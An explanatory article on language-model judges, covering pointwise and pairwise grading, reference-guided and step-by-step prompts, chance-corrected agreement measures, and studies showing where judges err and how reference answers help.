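# Reference-guided prompts for LLM judges: comparing an answer with a reference step by step

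## What a language-model judge is and how its verdicts are checked

A language-model judge, or LLM judge, is a large language model that grades the answers of other models or of people. Its prompt contains a question, one or more candidate answers and instructions for judging them. Its verdict can be a label such as "correct", a score, or the name of the better answer, often with a short explanation. Some developers train models specially for judging, but many judges are general-purpose chat models that have simply been prompted to grade.

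The method spread because human graders are slow and expensive, and because string comparison rejects correct answers that are worded differently from the reference. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) asked trivia questions of a chat version of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta. Human graders accepted 56.5% of its answers, while a program that required an exact match with a reference answer accepted 0.25%.

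*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gave the practice its usual name and used language-model judges to score chatbots on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions. Benchmarks still use judges this way, including the recent *MÖVE* (2026), which tests models for the German public sector. In training, a judge's verdicts can serve as the reward that a model learns to increase, and *CDRRM* (2026) generates written criteria for that purpose. Safety researchers also use judges. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), three models judged replies to users who showed signs of psychosis, using seven criteria that included whether the reply validated a delusion.

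### Pointwise and pairwise judging

A pointwise judge scores one answer at a time. A pairwise judge compares two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Some prompts also let it declare a tie or, as *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) notes, return "unclear".

The number of pairs a pairwise judge must compare grows roughly with the square of the number of models, so 6 models make 15 pairs and 60 make 1,770. Pointwise scoring requires fewer judgments when there are many models, but Zheng and colleagues warn that it can miss small differences between two answers and that its scores may shift more than pairwise verdicts when the judge model changes. Pairwise judges also have position bias, a tendency to favor whichever answer comes first (or second). When Zheng and colleagues swapped the order of two very similar answers,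 GPT-4, the most consistent of their three judges, kept its verdict in only 65% of cases.

According to *RealMath-Eval* (2026), pairwise judging is central to collecting preferences, while pointwise judging matters most where the absolute score counts, as in reward modeling, grading by rubric and feedback to students. Either kind of prompt can include a reference answer. A pointwise judge with a reference also receives two answers, but the prompt presents the reference as correct, and the judge gives a verdict only on the candidate.

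### One question under three prompts

In one of Zheng and colleagues' examples, a customer buys five novels at 20 dollars each, three history books at 30 and two philosophy books at 45, for a total of 280 dollars. The researchers showed GPT-4 two wrong answers, 115 and 295, and it judged 295 correct. In its explanation, GPT-4 gave the right subtotals (100, 90 and 90) but added them up to 295. When the researchers asked it the question alone, it answered 280.

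Suppose a candidate answer makes the same slip, with three correct subtotals and a total of 295. A pointwise judge could receive the question and the candidate answer under any of the following prompts. An open-ended prompt asks for an assessment and supplies no standard:

> Evaluate the quality of the answer. Explain your assessment briefly, then rate the answer from 1 to 10.

A reference-guided prompt contains a reference answer and asks the judge to use it:

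> Evaluate the quality of the answer, using the reference answer. Explain your assessment briefly, then rate the answer from 1 to 10.
>
> Reference answer: novels 100, history books 90, philosophy books 90; total 280 dollars.

A prompt for step-by-step comparison also prescribes the order of work:

> Evaluate the quality of the answer, using the reference answer. Compare the subtotals with the reference one at a time, then the total, and note each difference. Explain your assessment briefly, then rate the answer from 1 to 10.
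>
> Reference answer: novels 100, history books 90, philosophy books 90; total 280 dollars.

Under the open-ended prompt, the judge has to work out the right total itself and decide what "quality" means for an answer with good working and a wrong result. The reference-guided prompt supplies the right total and the working behind it (a reference that shows its working is called a reference solution). The judge no longer needs to do the sum, but it may still skim the candidate answer and approve it because the three subtotals look familiar. The step-by-step prompt also sets the order of the comparison. If the judge follows it, it writes down the mismatch between 295 and 280 before giving a rating. None of the prompts specifies how many points to deduct for the wrong total, so ratings of 3 and 7 would both comply.

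Published prompts usually differ from each other in several ways at once. The reference-guided prompt of Zheng and colleagues supplied a reference, told the judge to begin by comparing both candidates with it, and asked the judge to correct any mistakes. It also cut the criteria to correctness and helpfulness, while the default prompt had included others, such as depth and creativity. A gain from such a prompt could come from any of these changes.

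### Accuracy, agreement and self-consistency

Accuracy is how often a judge's verdict matches the label researchers treat as correct, usually a human expert's. Inter-judge agreement is how often different judges give the same verdict on the same item, right or wrong. Self-consistency is how often a judge repeats its verdict when it is run again on the same item.

Any of these measures can rise without the others. If two judges mark answers right or wrong, and each is 70% accurate with errors on exactly the same answers, they always agree. Two judges that are each 80% accurate but never err on the same answer agree only 60% of the time. Similarly, a single judge that makes the same mistakes on a fifth of the items in every run is perfectly self-consistent. A judge that errs on a new random tenth of the items in each run is more accurate, but two of its runs match on only 82% of them.

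Real judges show the same pattern. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 models. Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, repeated its verdicts almost perfectly, with a reliability of 0.992 out of 1. But on JudgeBench, whose labels rest on objective correctness, its chance-corrected agreement with the labels was 0.289, the third lowest of the 21. It also had the strongest position bias, and a judge that always leans towards the first answer can be very consistent. In the safety study *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), one judge gave 94% of the items identical scores across three runs, but agreement between the study's two judges fell just short of the conventional threshold.

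Self-consistency is the easiest of the three to check because it needs neither human labels nor a second model. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) therefore first checks whether a judge's scores hold steady across variants of the prompt, then compares the judge with humans. Self-consistency depends heavily on temperature, the setting that controls randomness in a model's output. Norman and colleagues cite earlier tests in which judges repeated more than 95% of their verdicts at temperature 0 and as few as 70% at temperature 1. The judge in *MÖVE* varied between runs even at temperature 0 with a fixed random seed.

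### Correcting for chance

Raw percentages have a known weakness. If nearly all answers are correct, two graders who call nearly everything correct will agree most of the time, whether or not they can tell a good answer from a bad one. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of items on which the two raters agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect, 0 when it is at chance level, and negative when it is below chance.

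Suppose a judge and a human each call 90 of 100 answers correct and agree on 86 of them. The counts must then be these:

| | Human: correct | Human: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 83 | 7 |
| Judge: incorrect | 7 | 3 |

By chance, both would label 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the answers "correct" and 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% "incorrect", so pₑ is 82%. Kappa is (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.22. It is so low because the judge caught only three of the ten answers that the human rejected, as the table shows. A judge that labeled all 100 answers correct would have a higher raw agreement, 90%, but a kappa of 0.

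The same 86% would give a kappa of 0.72 if both raters split their labels evenly, so kappa depends on the mix of answers as well as on the judge. This can also make a judge look worse than it is. In *Semiotic Relations and Proof Methods* (2026), three models labeled the structure of arguments, and the chance-corrected figure made some genres look less reliable even though raw agreement was highest there, because a few labels dominated those genres. It helps to see both raw agreement and the chance-corrected figure. Other reliability statistics depend even more on the answers being scored. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) describes a coefficient of 0.52 that looks like a property of the judge, although a scorer that made no errors would get the same value on the same answers.

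Studies also report several other measures. Quadratic weighted kappa, used for ordered grades, weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a miss by three grades counts nine times as much as a miss by one. Krippendorff's alpha compares observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of raters, with missing data, and with either labels or numerical scores. By convention, 0.80 is good and 0.67 is the lowest value that supports even tentative conclusions. Correlation measures whether two sets of scores (or, in its rank form, two orderings) rise and fall together. Mean absolute error is the average distance, in points, between the judge's score and the human score. A judge that always gives two points too many has a perfect correlation with the human scores but a mean absolute error of 2.

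### How raw agreement flatters a judge

In the field's best-known result, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's pairwise verdicts on MT-Bench matched those of human experts in 85% of cases, while the humans matched each other in 81%. Both figures exclude ties. With ties included, they were 66% and 63%. These are raw percentages, which include agreement by chance. Chance agreement between three possible verdicts is about a third, so 66% corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.49.

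Norman and colleagues found much the same on MT-Bench with models from 2026. The best judges had raw agreement near 85% and a kappa of about 0.5. Chance correction, their explanation for the gap, can account for only part of it, because with chance agreement at one third, 85% raw agreement would still give a kappa of about 0.78. I expect most of the gap arises because their raw figure excludes the items that humans called ties, while their kappa apparently includes them.

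Thakur and colleagues chose a task without such complications. Nine models answered 400 trivia questions, and eleven LLM judges compared each answer with a list of reference answers and returned one word, "correct" or "incorrect". Two string-matching programs also graded the answers for comparison. The human graders rarely disagreed, and on average each matched the majority on 98.5% of the answers.

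The researchers report Scott's pi, which is like kappa but computes chance agreement from the pooled labels of both raters. Kappa uses each rater's own rates, so it partly removes the differences in leniency that the researchers want to measure. (The two are equal in the worked example above because the judge and the human label answers "correct" equally often.) Nearly all the judges had high raw agreement with the humans. Llama-3 8B's was well above 80%, but its pi was only 0.59. The table shows the effect on its scores, giving the percentage of answers that each grader accepted for four of the nine models; "contains" is a program that accepts any answer in which a reference appears word for word.

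| Model that answered | Humans | Llama-3 8B | Llama-3 70B | "Contains" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B base | 62.50 | 76.00 | 64.25 | 50.75 |
| Llama-2 13B chat | 56.50 | 82.75 | 64.00 | 46.25 |
| Llama-2 70B chat | 72.25 | 85.25 | 75.75 | 59.50 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 91.50 | 97.25 | 92.75 | 70.00 |

Llama-3 8B scored all nine models too high, by 13 points on average. It also gave the two Llama-2 chat models nearly the same score, although the human scores for them were almost 16 points apart. Even judges with more than 90% raw agreement could be over 10 points off. Judges with a pi above 0.80 gave scores within about 5 points of the human ones.

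A grader with a low pi can still be useful for ranking models. The "contains" program had a pi of only 0.64 and was too strict with every model, but it was consistently strict, and its ranking of the nine models correlated with the human ranking at 0.99. Llama-3 70B had a higher pi, 0.88, but a lower ranking correlation, 0.93. The program is therefore suitable for finding out which model is better, but not for publishing scores or rewarding single answers in training.

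The best judges missed some kinds of wrong answer much more often than others. Among one Llama-2 model's answers, GPT-4 Turbo caught 98% of those that named a wrong person or thing, but only 34% of those that gave just part of the required answer. The human graders had a written rule that such partial answers are wrong, such as "December" when the reference is "December 20", but the judges' standard prompt did not include it. With longer, more detailed prompts that added guidelines, the strongest judges agreed with the humans slightly more, and the weaker ones agreed with them less.

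## What an open-ended judging prompt leaves undecided

Open-ended prompts have high interpretive flexibility, which means they allow many defensible readings of what the judge should assess and by what standard. This can happen even when the judge has a reference answer. The standard prompt that Thakur and colleagues gave their trivia judges had no rule on partial answers, so a judge could defensibly accept or reject "December" when the reference was "December 20".

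Verdicts on the same answer can also differ by chance. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that judges flipped an average of 13.6% of verdicts between runs at temperature 1.0, or about 14 questions in a 100-question benchmark. A judge can also err because it lacks knowledge. If it cannot work out that the book order costs 280 dollars, it will misjudge an answer of 295 dollars however clear the standard is.

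A few rough checks help tell these causes apart. If the same judge changes its verdict when it runs again, the cause is chance. If it changes its verdict once it has the right answer, it lacked knowledge. If two judges both have the right answer and repeat their own verdicts but still disagree, they are probably applying different standards, though one of them may just be careless. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) describes such a case, in which the judges were reasonably self-consistent but disagreed substantially with each other. The paper suggests that some of the safety criteria may be underspecified. Taking a majority over many runs reduces random variation but doesn't remove this kind of disagreement, because it only makes each judge's own reading more stable.

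The usual output format also hides the problem. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) points out that a rater who must pick one option on an underspecified task conveys less information than one who may mark every option that fits.

### Which qualities count and how to weigh them

The instruction "evaluate the quality of the answer" does not define quality. For a reply to a medical question, it could mean accuracy, brevity, a reassuring tone or a clear warning to see a doctor. Naming the criteria helps only to the extent that the names are clear. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) cites a detailed rubric that OpenAI's judge model uses to look for political bias in ChatGPT. The rubric lists asymmetric coverage as a fault, but if the evidence favors one side of a dispute, people can disagree about whether a reply that reflects this is asymmetric. Judges may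 also blur criteria that the prompt keeps apart. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) warns that they often conflate fluency with relevance.

Even perfectly clear criteria can leave the winner open. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, give the example of someone who asks how to get to campus. Answer A offers two options, walking and the bus, and mentions cost. Answer B recommends one option in at most 12 words. Each answer passes two of four criteria:

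| Criterion | A | B | First weighting | Second weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names two travel options | pass | fail | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Mentions travel cost | pass | fail | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Selects one option | fail | pass | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Uses at most 12 words | fail | pass | 0.15 | 0.35 |

A wins by 0.70 to 0.30 under the first weighting and loses by the same margin under the second. The rubric permits both weightings, so a judge that picks a winner has added its own value judgment. Pan and colleagues call this "silent value completion" when the added judgment is undeclared.

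To see how readily judges do this without other difficulties, the researchers showed the judge no answers, only a list of which of two answers was better on each of five criteria. The judge was to name a winner only if one answer was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. If the criteria conflicted, it had to return "underdetermined", and the prompt banned inferred weights and majority voting. Six open-weight models with reasoning off or unavailable were correct on all 2,855 pairs without a conflict. On the 1,345 pairs with a conflict, they still named a winner in 9% (Mistral-Small-24B) to 81% (GLM-4-9B) of cases. In 577 cases, a model chose the same answer after the researchers swapped the two, and that answer was always the one that won on more criteria.

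This is a failure to follow an explicit rule, and reasoning nearly eliminated it. Three models with reasoning on broke the rule twice in 9,720 judgments. But reasoning cannot supply a rule that the prompt lacks. When GPT-6.1-sol judged real text under a rubric without a trade-off rule, it did not state the premise behind its verdict in 29.8% of 400 verified conflicts.

### Judges that depart from their stated criteria

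A judge can also score every criterion and then reach an overall verdict that does not follow from the scores. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, tested this on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user requests. Four models compared pairs of answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict. The researchers fitted formulas that predict the overall verdict from the five criterion scores, first as a weighted sum and then with squares and interactions. They call the share of variance that the better formula explains "schematic adherence". The rest is unexplained:

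| Judge | Unexplained variance |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 45% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 52% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60–61% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87–91% |

Scores on most pairs of criteria also correlated above 0.93, so the judges barely distinguished between qualities that the rubric defines separately.

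Feuer and colleagues conclude that many popular judges fail to implement their rubrics. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) treats the unexplained variance in verdicts as implicit bias. But the prompt told the judges to think about how to weigh the criteria "for this particular task and knowledge domain". A judge that gives the most weight to correctness for a math question and to style for a poem is following that instruction. No single formula fits both verdicts, so the difference counts as unexplained variance. Failed outputs may add to it, because the software could not extract a verdict from about 13% to 17% of DeepSeek's judgments in these settings and recorded "no preference" instead. The figures therefore mix real departures from the rubric with differences in weighting that the prompt allowed, and all four models are now old. The high correlations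 between criteria are harder to attribute to the prompt, which told judges not to mix criteria.

### What each point on the scale means

If judges rate answers from 1 to 10 and the prompt doesn't describe any of the scores, one judge can give a 7 to a good answer while another gives a 7 to a mediocre one. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), 12 judges rated single answers without a reference. Their ratings changed from run to run and clustered near the top of the scale, so they did little to distinguish good answers from weaker ones.

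The choice of numbers on the rating scale can matter too. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten recent models rate the toxicity of 521 sentences on four scales, converted all the ratings to a range of 1 to 7 and compared them with human averages. Changing only the scale moved a judge's average error by up to 0.93 points. The main cause was a scale from −3 to 3, on which judges rated toxicity too high by 0.31 points on average, probably because zero looks like "neutral". A harmless sentence belongs at −3, so a judge that gives it 0 has in effect rated it 4 out of 7. Longer prompts that described each point reduced the problem. Among the other three scales, changing the scale moved the average by only 0.07 points. For sentiment, a less subjective quality, the choice of scale mattered little throughout.

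In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) tested whether scores stay stable even when the prompt describes every point on the scale. Their standard prompt described scores 1 to 5 in rising order and contained no reference answer. The variants kept the meaning of each score but listed the descriptions from 5 to 1 or in random order, or replaced the number labels with letters (E to A) or Roman numerals. Five models judged 5,421 answers from four benchmarks at temperature 0. The table gives the rank correlation between the models' scores and human scores on FLASK, one of the four benchmarks.

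| Judge | Standard | 5 to 1 | Random order | Letters | Roman numerals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.553 | 0.575 | 0.559 | 0.556 | 0.554 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.516 | 0.518 | 0.500 | 0.531 | 0.507 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.532 | 0.535 | 0.512 | 0.539 | 0.526 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.504 | 0.489 | 0.478 | 0.487 | 0.461 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.495 | 0.492 | 0.476 | 0.488 | 0.496 |

These changes are modest, and some are improvements. Random order lowered the correlation for every judge except GPT-4o. Qwen3-8B, the smallest model, had the largest drops. On the 320 answers of another benchmark, random order cut its correlation from 0.66 to 0.51, although that correlation was with GPT-4.1's scores rather than human scores.

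Li and colleagues report correlations and how often each judge gave each score, but not the average shift in points, so the table does not show how far individual scores moved. The counts suggest that order and labels had little effect on the overall spread of scores, except for Qwen3-8B.

The reference answer's score had a much larger effect. FLASK comes with reference answers that score 5 points. The researchers had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o produce weaker ones scoring 1 to 4, with one model writing and the other checking, and then showed the judges one reference at a time with its score. When the reference scored 1 to 4, DeepSeek-V3 and both Qwen models tended to give the candidate answer a similar score. Qwen3-8B's correlations changed by as much as 0.2. Judges generally agreed better with humans when the reference had a higher score, and the two Qwen models benefited only from references that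 scored 4 or 5. DeepSeek-V3 gave more than half of the answers a 5 when it had no reference, and a reference that scored 5 corrected this.

Li and colleagues therefore recommend full-mark references. Their test does not separate the effect of the reference's score from that of its text, because a reference worth 2 points is also a worse answer. Either way, a judge can use a scored reference to fix one point on the scale, which may pull other scores towards that point.

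### How far an answer may differ from the correct one

Suppose the reference names four steps a company is taking to cut its emissions, and the candidate answer names three. A judge given the reference still has to decide whether three are enough. It also has to decide whether to accept an answer that rounds a figure, leaves out a unit or adds something the reference does not mention.

Mankour, Chafai and colleagues (2025), in *Climate Finance Bench*, measured how much turns on this. Their benchmark contains 330 questions about companies' sustainability reports, with reference answers from analysts. Human graders labeled a model's answers as correct, incomplete (on the right track but missing key details) or incorrect. Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded the same answers with the question and the reference answer in its prompt:

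| Human label | Judge: incorrect | Judge: incomplete | Judge: correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | 83 | 6 | 4 |
| Incomplete | 25 | 24 | 14 |
| Correct | 18 | 36 | 120 |

Under strict matching, which requires the same label, Claude agreed with the humans on 227 answers, or 69%. Under loose matching, which treats "correct" and "incomplete" as one label, it agreed on 277, or 84%. Loose matching also makes chance agreement more likely, so the gain in kappa is smaller, from 0.51 to 0.64. Of the 103 strict disagreements, 81 involved the label "incomplete", and Claude used that label for only 24 of the 63 answers that humans had called incomplete. A much smaller judge, Llama 3.1 8B, did about as well as Claude under loose matching (280 answers) but far worse under strict matching (179). Both judges could usually tell a wrong answer from one that was at least partly right, and they differed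 mainly in where they drew the line between "incomplete" and "correct". A single annotator seems to have labeled each answer, so it is unknown how often two people would have agreed on "incomplete".

Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Case Law*, found a similar boundary problem with questions about South Korean fire-safety statutes. The judge, GPT-4o, received the official answer and had to accept a candidate answer if it was factually correct and "sufficiently comprehensive relative to the gold answer", but the prompt did not define "sufficiently". The judge agreed with human raters in 88.3% of cases (a kappa of about 0.74). In nearly all the disagreements, the judge rejected an answer that humans accepted (10.8% of all cases, compared with 0.9% for the reverse).

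According to the researchers, the judge penalized some answers for giving too little detail and others for giving more than a concise official answer. One question was whether any part of an open-air vehicle ramp can do without fire detectors. The official answer cited an exemption for places where air flows freely to the outside and advised asking the local fire station. The candidate answer listed all eight exemptions in the technical standard, including the relevant one. The judge marked it incorrect, but the human raters marked it correct. A strict grader could defend the judge's verdict, because the list also covered bathrooms and foundries, which have nothing to do with ramps. The disagreement is about how much irrelevant material a correct answer may contain, which the prompt didn't specify.

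More detailed instructions can make a judge stricter without making it more accurate. In a second experiment, Vaugrante and Hagendorff gave ten models the verified answers to 600 very hard questions and asked them to mark another model's answers correct or incorrect. Average accuracy was 96.5%, and the level of detail in the prompt barely changed it. Wrong answers that the judge accepted made up 81.3% of the errors with a minimal prompt, but 52.4% with a long prompt that contained rules and examples. Most of the labels in this experiment came from the judges' majority votes, so the accuracy figures may be too high.

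### How much credit partial work earns

The book order with three correct subtotals and a wrong total could earn a 3 or a 7. Professional graders face such choices too, even with an official grading scale. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three trained examiners and 26 language models graded the same 15 essay answers to questions in the style of the Thai bar exam. All of them had the reference answer and the official grading regulation, which combines the correctness of the conclusion with the quality of the reasoning.

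For ten of the answers, the regulation made clear how to grade them, and the examiners' scores were close, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.75. For the other five, which all answered one question, alpha was −0.34, worse than chance. The examiners disagreed about answers that reached the right conclusion but did not cite the section of the code that decides the case. The regulation does not specify whether such reasoning is unusable or good. One examiner gave these answers 1 or 2 points out of 10, and the other two gave them 6 to 8.

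The models did not split the way the examiners did. On the contested answers, 22 of the 26 models gave average scores between 5 and 8, and none consistently applied the strict view. On all 15 answers, a panel of three leading models reached an alpha of 0.77, against 0.36 for the examiners. The regulation had a gap that most of the models filled in the same way, so the panel's higher alpha does not show that the regulation was clear.

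### Order and length as tie-breakers

An irrelevant feature such as the order of the answers can decide a verdict when the judging standard does not. In the experiment by Pan and colleagues, 518 of the pairs with conflicting criteria had each answer winning on the same number of criteria, so even a majority rule gave no winner. Two of the six models always returned "underdetermined" on these pairs, as the rule required. The other four sometimes named a winner, always the answer that came first. When one answer was at least as good on every criterion and better on some, all six models chose it in both orders.

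Length can also act as a tie-breaker when the prompt does not specify how much detail an answer should include. A judge can then reward a long answer as complete or penalize it as padded. This effect seems to have weakened, since Norman and colleagues measured almost no length bias in any of their 21 models.

A detailed standard does not fully remove order effects. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) tested six judges that scored single answers with explicit rubrics, and found that the scores depended on both the position of the score options and the order of the criteria. Combining scores from a few randomly ordered versions of the prompt was enough to correct the effect of option position, but this improved agreement with humans only for strongly biased judges.

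### Methods aimed at each gap

Writing down every missing rule doesn't fully solve the problem. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) studied 60 requirements that a prompt might include or omit, in tasks other than judging. Models often met the omitted requirements, but inconsistently, and putting all the requirements into one prompt made performance worse.

A clearer rule can also be wrong. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), a model rewrote the rubric clauses that judges had read differently. On SummEval, a collection of news summaries with human ratings, the judges then agreed more with each other but no more with the human ratings. The paper recommends using disagreement between judges to find ambiguous clauses, and human labels or the original instructions to decide what those clauses should mean.

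The table pairs each gap with the methods that address it most directly. The last row covers what fills the gaps.

| What the prompt leaves undecided | Example | Method aimed at it |
|---|---|---|
| Which qualities count | Does tone matter in a medical reply? | A short list of defined criteria, with human labels to settle disputed terms |
| How to weigh them | Two options with costs, or one brief recommendation? | Stated weights or priorities, or an "underdetermined" verdict when criteria conflict |
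| What each score means | Is a 7 good or mediocre? | A description of each point, scored examples, a full-mark reference answer |
| How far wording, precision and completeness may vary | "December" for "December 20" | A reference answer with rules for using it, and step-by-step comparison |
| How much credit partial work earns | Three correct subtotals and a wrong total | A marking scheme that assigns points to steps and results |
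| Nothing in itself, but order and length can fill any of these gaps | The first of two evenly matched answers wins | Judging in both orders or several random ones, and a rule on how much detail to expect |

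## The reference answer as knowledge the judge may lack

Even with a perfectly clear standard, a judge can err because it does not know the right answer. The main argument for giving it a reference has three premises:

1. Without a reference, a judge has to work out the correct answer itself before it can tell whether a candidate answer is correct.
2. A judge that cannot work it out falls back on how plausible the candidate answer looks.
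3. A correct reference replaces solving with comparing, which is easier.

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) compare the judge to a student grading an exam: nobody would trust the student to grade a question the student could not answer, unless there was an answer key. The premises hold fairly well for questions with one correct answer, but each has exceptions.

### The 2023 test on math questions

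Zheng and colleagues tried three prompts on ten math questions from MT-Bench. GPT-4 compared the answers of two early open-weight models, LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B, in both orders, for a total of 20 judgments per prompt. A judgment counted as a failure if GPT-4 called an incorrect answer correct.

| Prompt | Instruction to GPT-4 | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Compare the two answers | 14 of 20 |
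| Chain of thought | Solve the question first, then compare both answers with your solution | 6 of 20 |
| Reference-guided | Compare both answers with the reference answer | 3 of 20 |

GPT-4 had written the reference itself, in a separate run without the candidate answers, so the reference contained nothing that GPT-4 could not have worked out. Some of MT-Bench's references later turned out to be wrong. With the chain-of-thought prompt, GPT-4 could see the candidate answers while it solved the question, and in many cases its working repeated a candidate's mistake. Solving the question separately removed the influence of the candidate answers.

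One reasoning puzzle shows how strongly the candidates' answers can influence the judge. Oranges cost more than apples and less than bananas, and the question is whether bananas therefore cost more than both. Both candidates answered "false". GPT-4 rated both answers accurate and preferred the one with the clearer explanation. When given the puzzle alone, it answered "true".

The test is too small to rank the two better prompts, since a gap of three failures in 20 could easily be chance. The drop from 14 failures is more convincing, but part of it may be because both better prompts also had narrower criteria than the default and included an instruction for GPT-4 to correct mistakes.

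### Judges on questions they got wrong

Krumdick and colleagues ran a much larger test that included references written or corrected by people. They used 200 questions, 40 from the math and reasoning parts of MT-Bench and 160 new ones about business and finance. Six models answered every question, which gave 1,200 answers. Three analysts labeled each answer as correct or incorrect. They could see the human reference, which may have biased their labels towards it. The researchers dropped the answers without a clear majority, about 13% of the total.

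Five of the six models then judged the answers with no reference, with a reference the judge had written itself, or with the human reference. Each verdict was the majority of five runs. Because the judges had also answered the questions, the researchers could separate the questions each judge got right from those it got wrong. The table gives Cohen's kappa between judge and human labels when the judge graded one answer at a time.

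| Judge | Judge's own answer | No reference | Self-written | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | correct | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | wrong | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | correct | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | wrong | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| Phi 4 | correct | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Phi 4 | wrong | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.57 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | correct | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | wrong | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.59 |
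| Qwen 2.5 7B | correct | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | wrong | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.55 |

Without a reference, every judge except Yi agreed with the humans much less on questions it had got wrong. The human reference nearly closed this gap, raising kappa by 0.33 to 0.51 on those questions and by 0.12 to 0.23 on the others. So most of the difficulty lay in finding the right answer. If hard questions simply produced answers that were harder to grade, a reference would have left most of the gap in place.

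Comparisons along a row are safer than comparisons between rows, because the mix of right and wrong answers differs between the two groups of questions. GPT-4o's overall kappa with human references was 0.68, higher than in either group. On the questions GPT-4o got wrong, the margins of error are wide, at about 0.12 either way, but the jump from 0.21 to 0.67 is far outside them.

GPT-4o's kappa without a reference was 0.48 across all questions, but this overall figure does not show how poorly it judged the questions it could not answer. Those tend to be the hardest questions in a benchmark, where a stronger candidate model is most likely to have knowledge the judge lacks.

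Good references can make up for a weaker judge, at least in pointwise grading. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, reached an overall kappa of 0.63 with human references, while GPT-4o reached 0.52 with references it had written itself. When the judges had to pick the correct answer from a pair, GPT-4o did better, with 0.64 to Qwen's 0.56.

### Questions the judge can already solve

A reference can help a judge even on questions the judge can answer, so it can do more than supply missing knowledge. On such questions, GPT-4o gained little from a reference in pointwise grading but much more when comparing pairs. Each pair contained one correct and one incorrect answer, and if the judge changed its choice when the order changed, the verdict was counted as a tie. GPT-4o's kappa on these pairs was 0.51 without a reference, 0.78 with its own reference and 0.86 with the human one.

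Most of that gain came from a solution GPT-4o could already produce. As in the MT-Bench test, the judge could be able to solve a question and still not use the right solution while grading. On the questions GPT-4o had got wrong, its own reference did not help (kappa went from 0.28 to 0.14, a drop within the margin of error), while the human reference raised kappa to 0.80.

A self-written reference is therefore worth trying when the judge usually gets such questions right, but it is a poor choice for the hardest ones. None of the five judges was a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers, so the results do not show whether current reasoning models still benefit from a reference on questions they can solve. Testing this would require the same split with newer judges.

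### When checking is easier than solving

An obvious objection to the argument is that a judge may not need to solve the question. One MT-Bench question asks for an *x* such that 4*x*³ − 9*x* − 14 = 0. Solving the cubic takes some work, but to check the answer *x* = 2, the judge only has to confirm that 32 − 18 − 14 = 0. A judge can also reject a long solution after finding a single false step.

The advantage depends on the claims in the candidate answer. If these include the claim that 2 is the only real solution, the judge also has to more or less solve the equation to rule out any others, for instance by factoring the expression into (*x* − 2)(4*x*² + 8*x* + 7) and showing that the second factor has no real roots.

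In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) measured how much easier checking is than solving in practice. They had GPT-4o answer difficult questions several times and kept those it got right only some of the time. From these they built 350 pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. A judge saw each pair in both orders and scored a point only if its two verdicts together favored the correct answer. The researchers also asked four of the models to solve the questions directly. The table gives the percentage of questions each model solved or judged correctly.

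| Model | Math: solved | Math: judged | Coding: solved | Coding: judged | All: solved | All: judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.9 | 75.0 | 73.8 | 59.5 | 54.6 | 56.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.7 | 66.1 | 88.1 | 64.3 | 64.6 | 64.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 67.9 | 69.6 | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.7 | 56.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 37.5 | 64.3 | 64.3 | 26.2 | 40.3 | 47.1 |

(For Llama, the published table lists 67.9 under reasoning and 63.3 under math. The two must be swapped, because 63.3% of the 56 math questions is not a whole number.)

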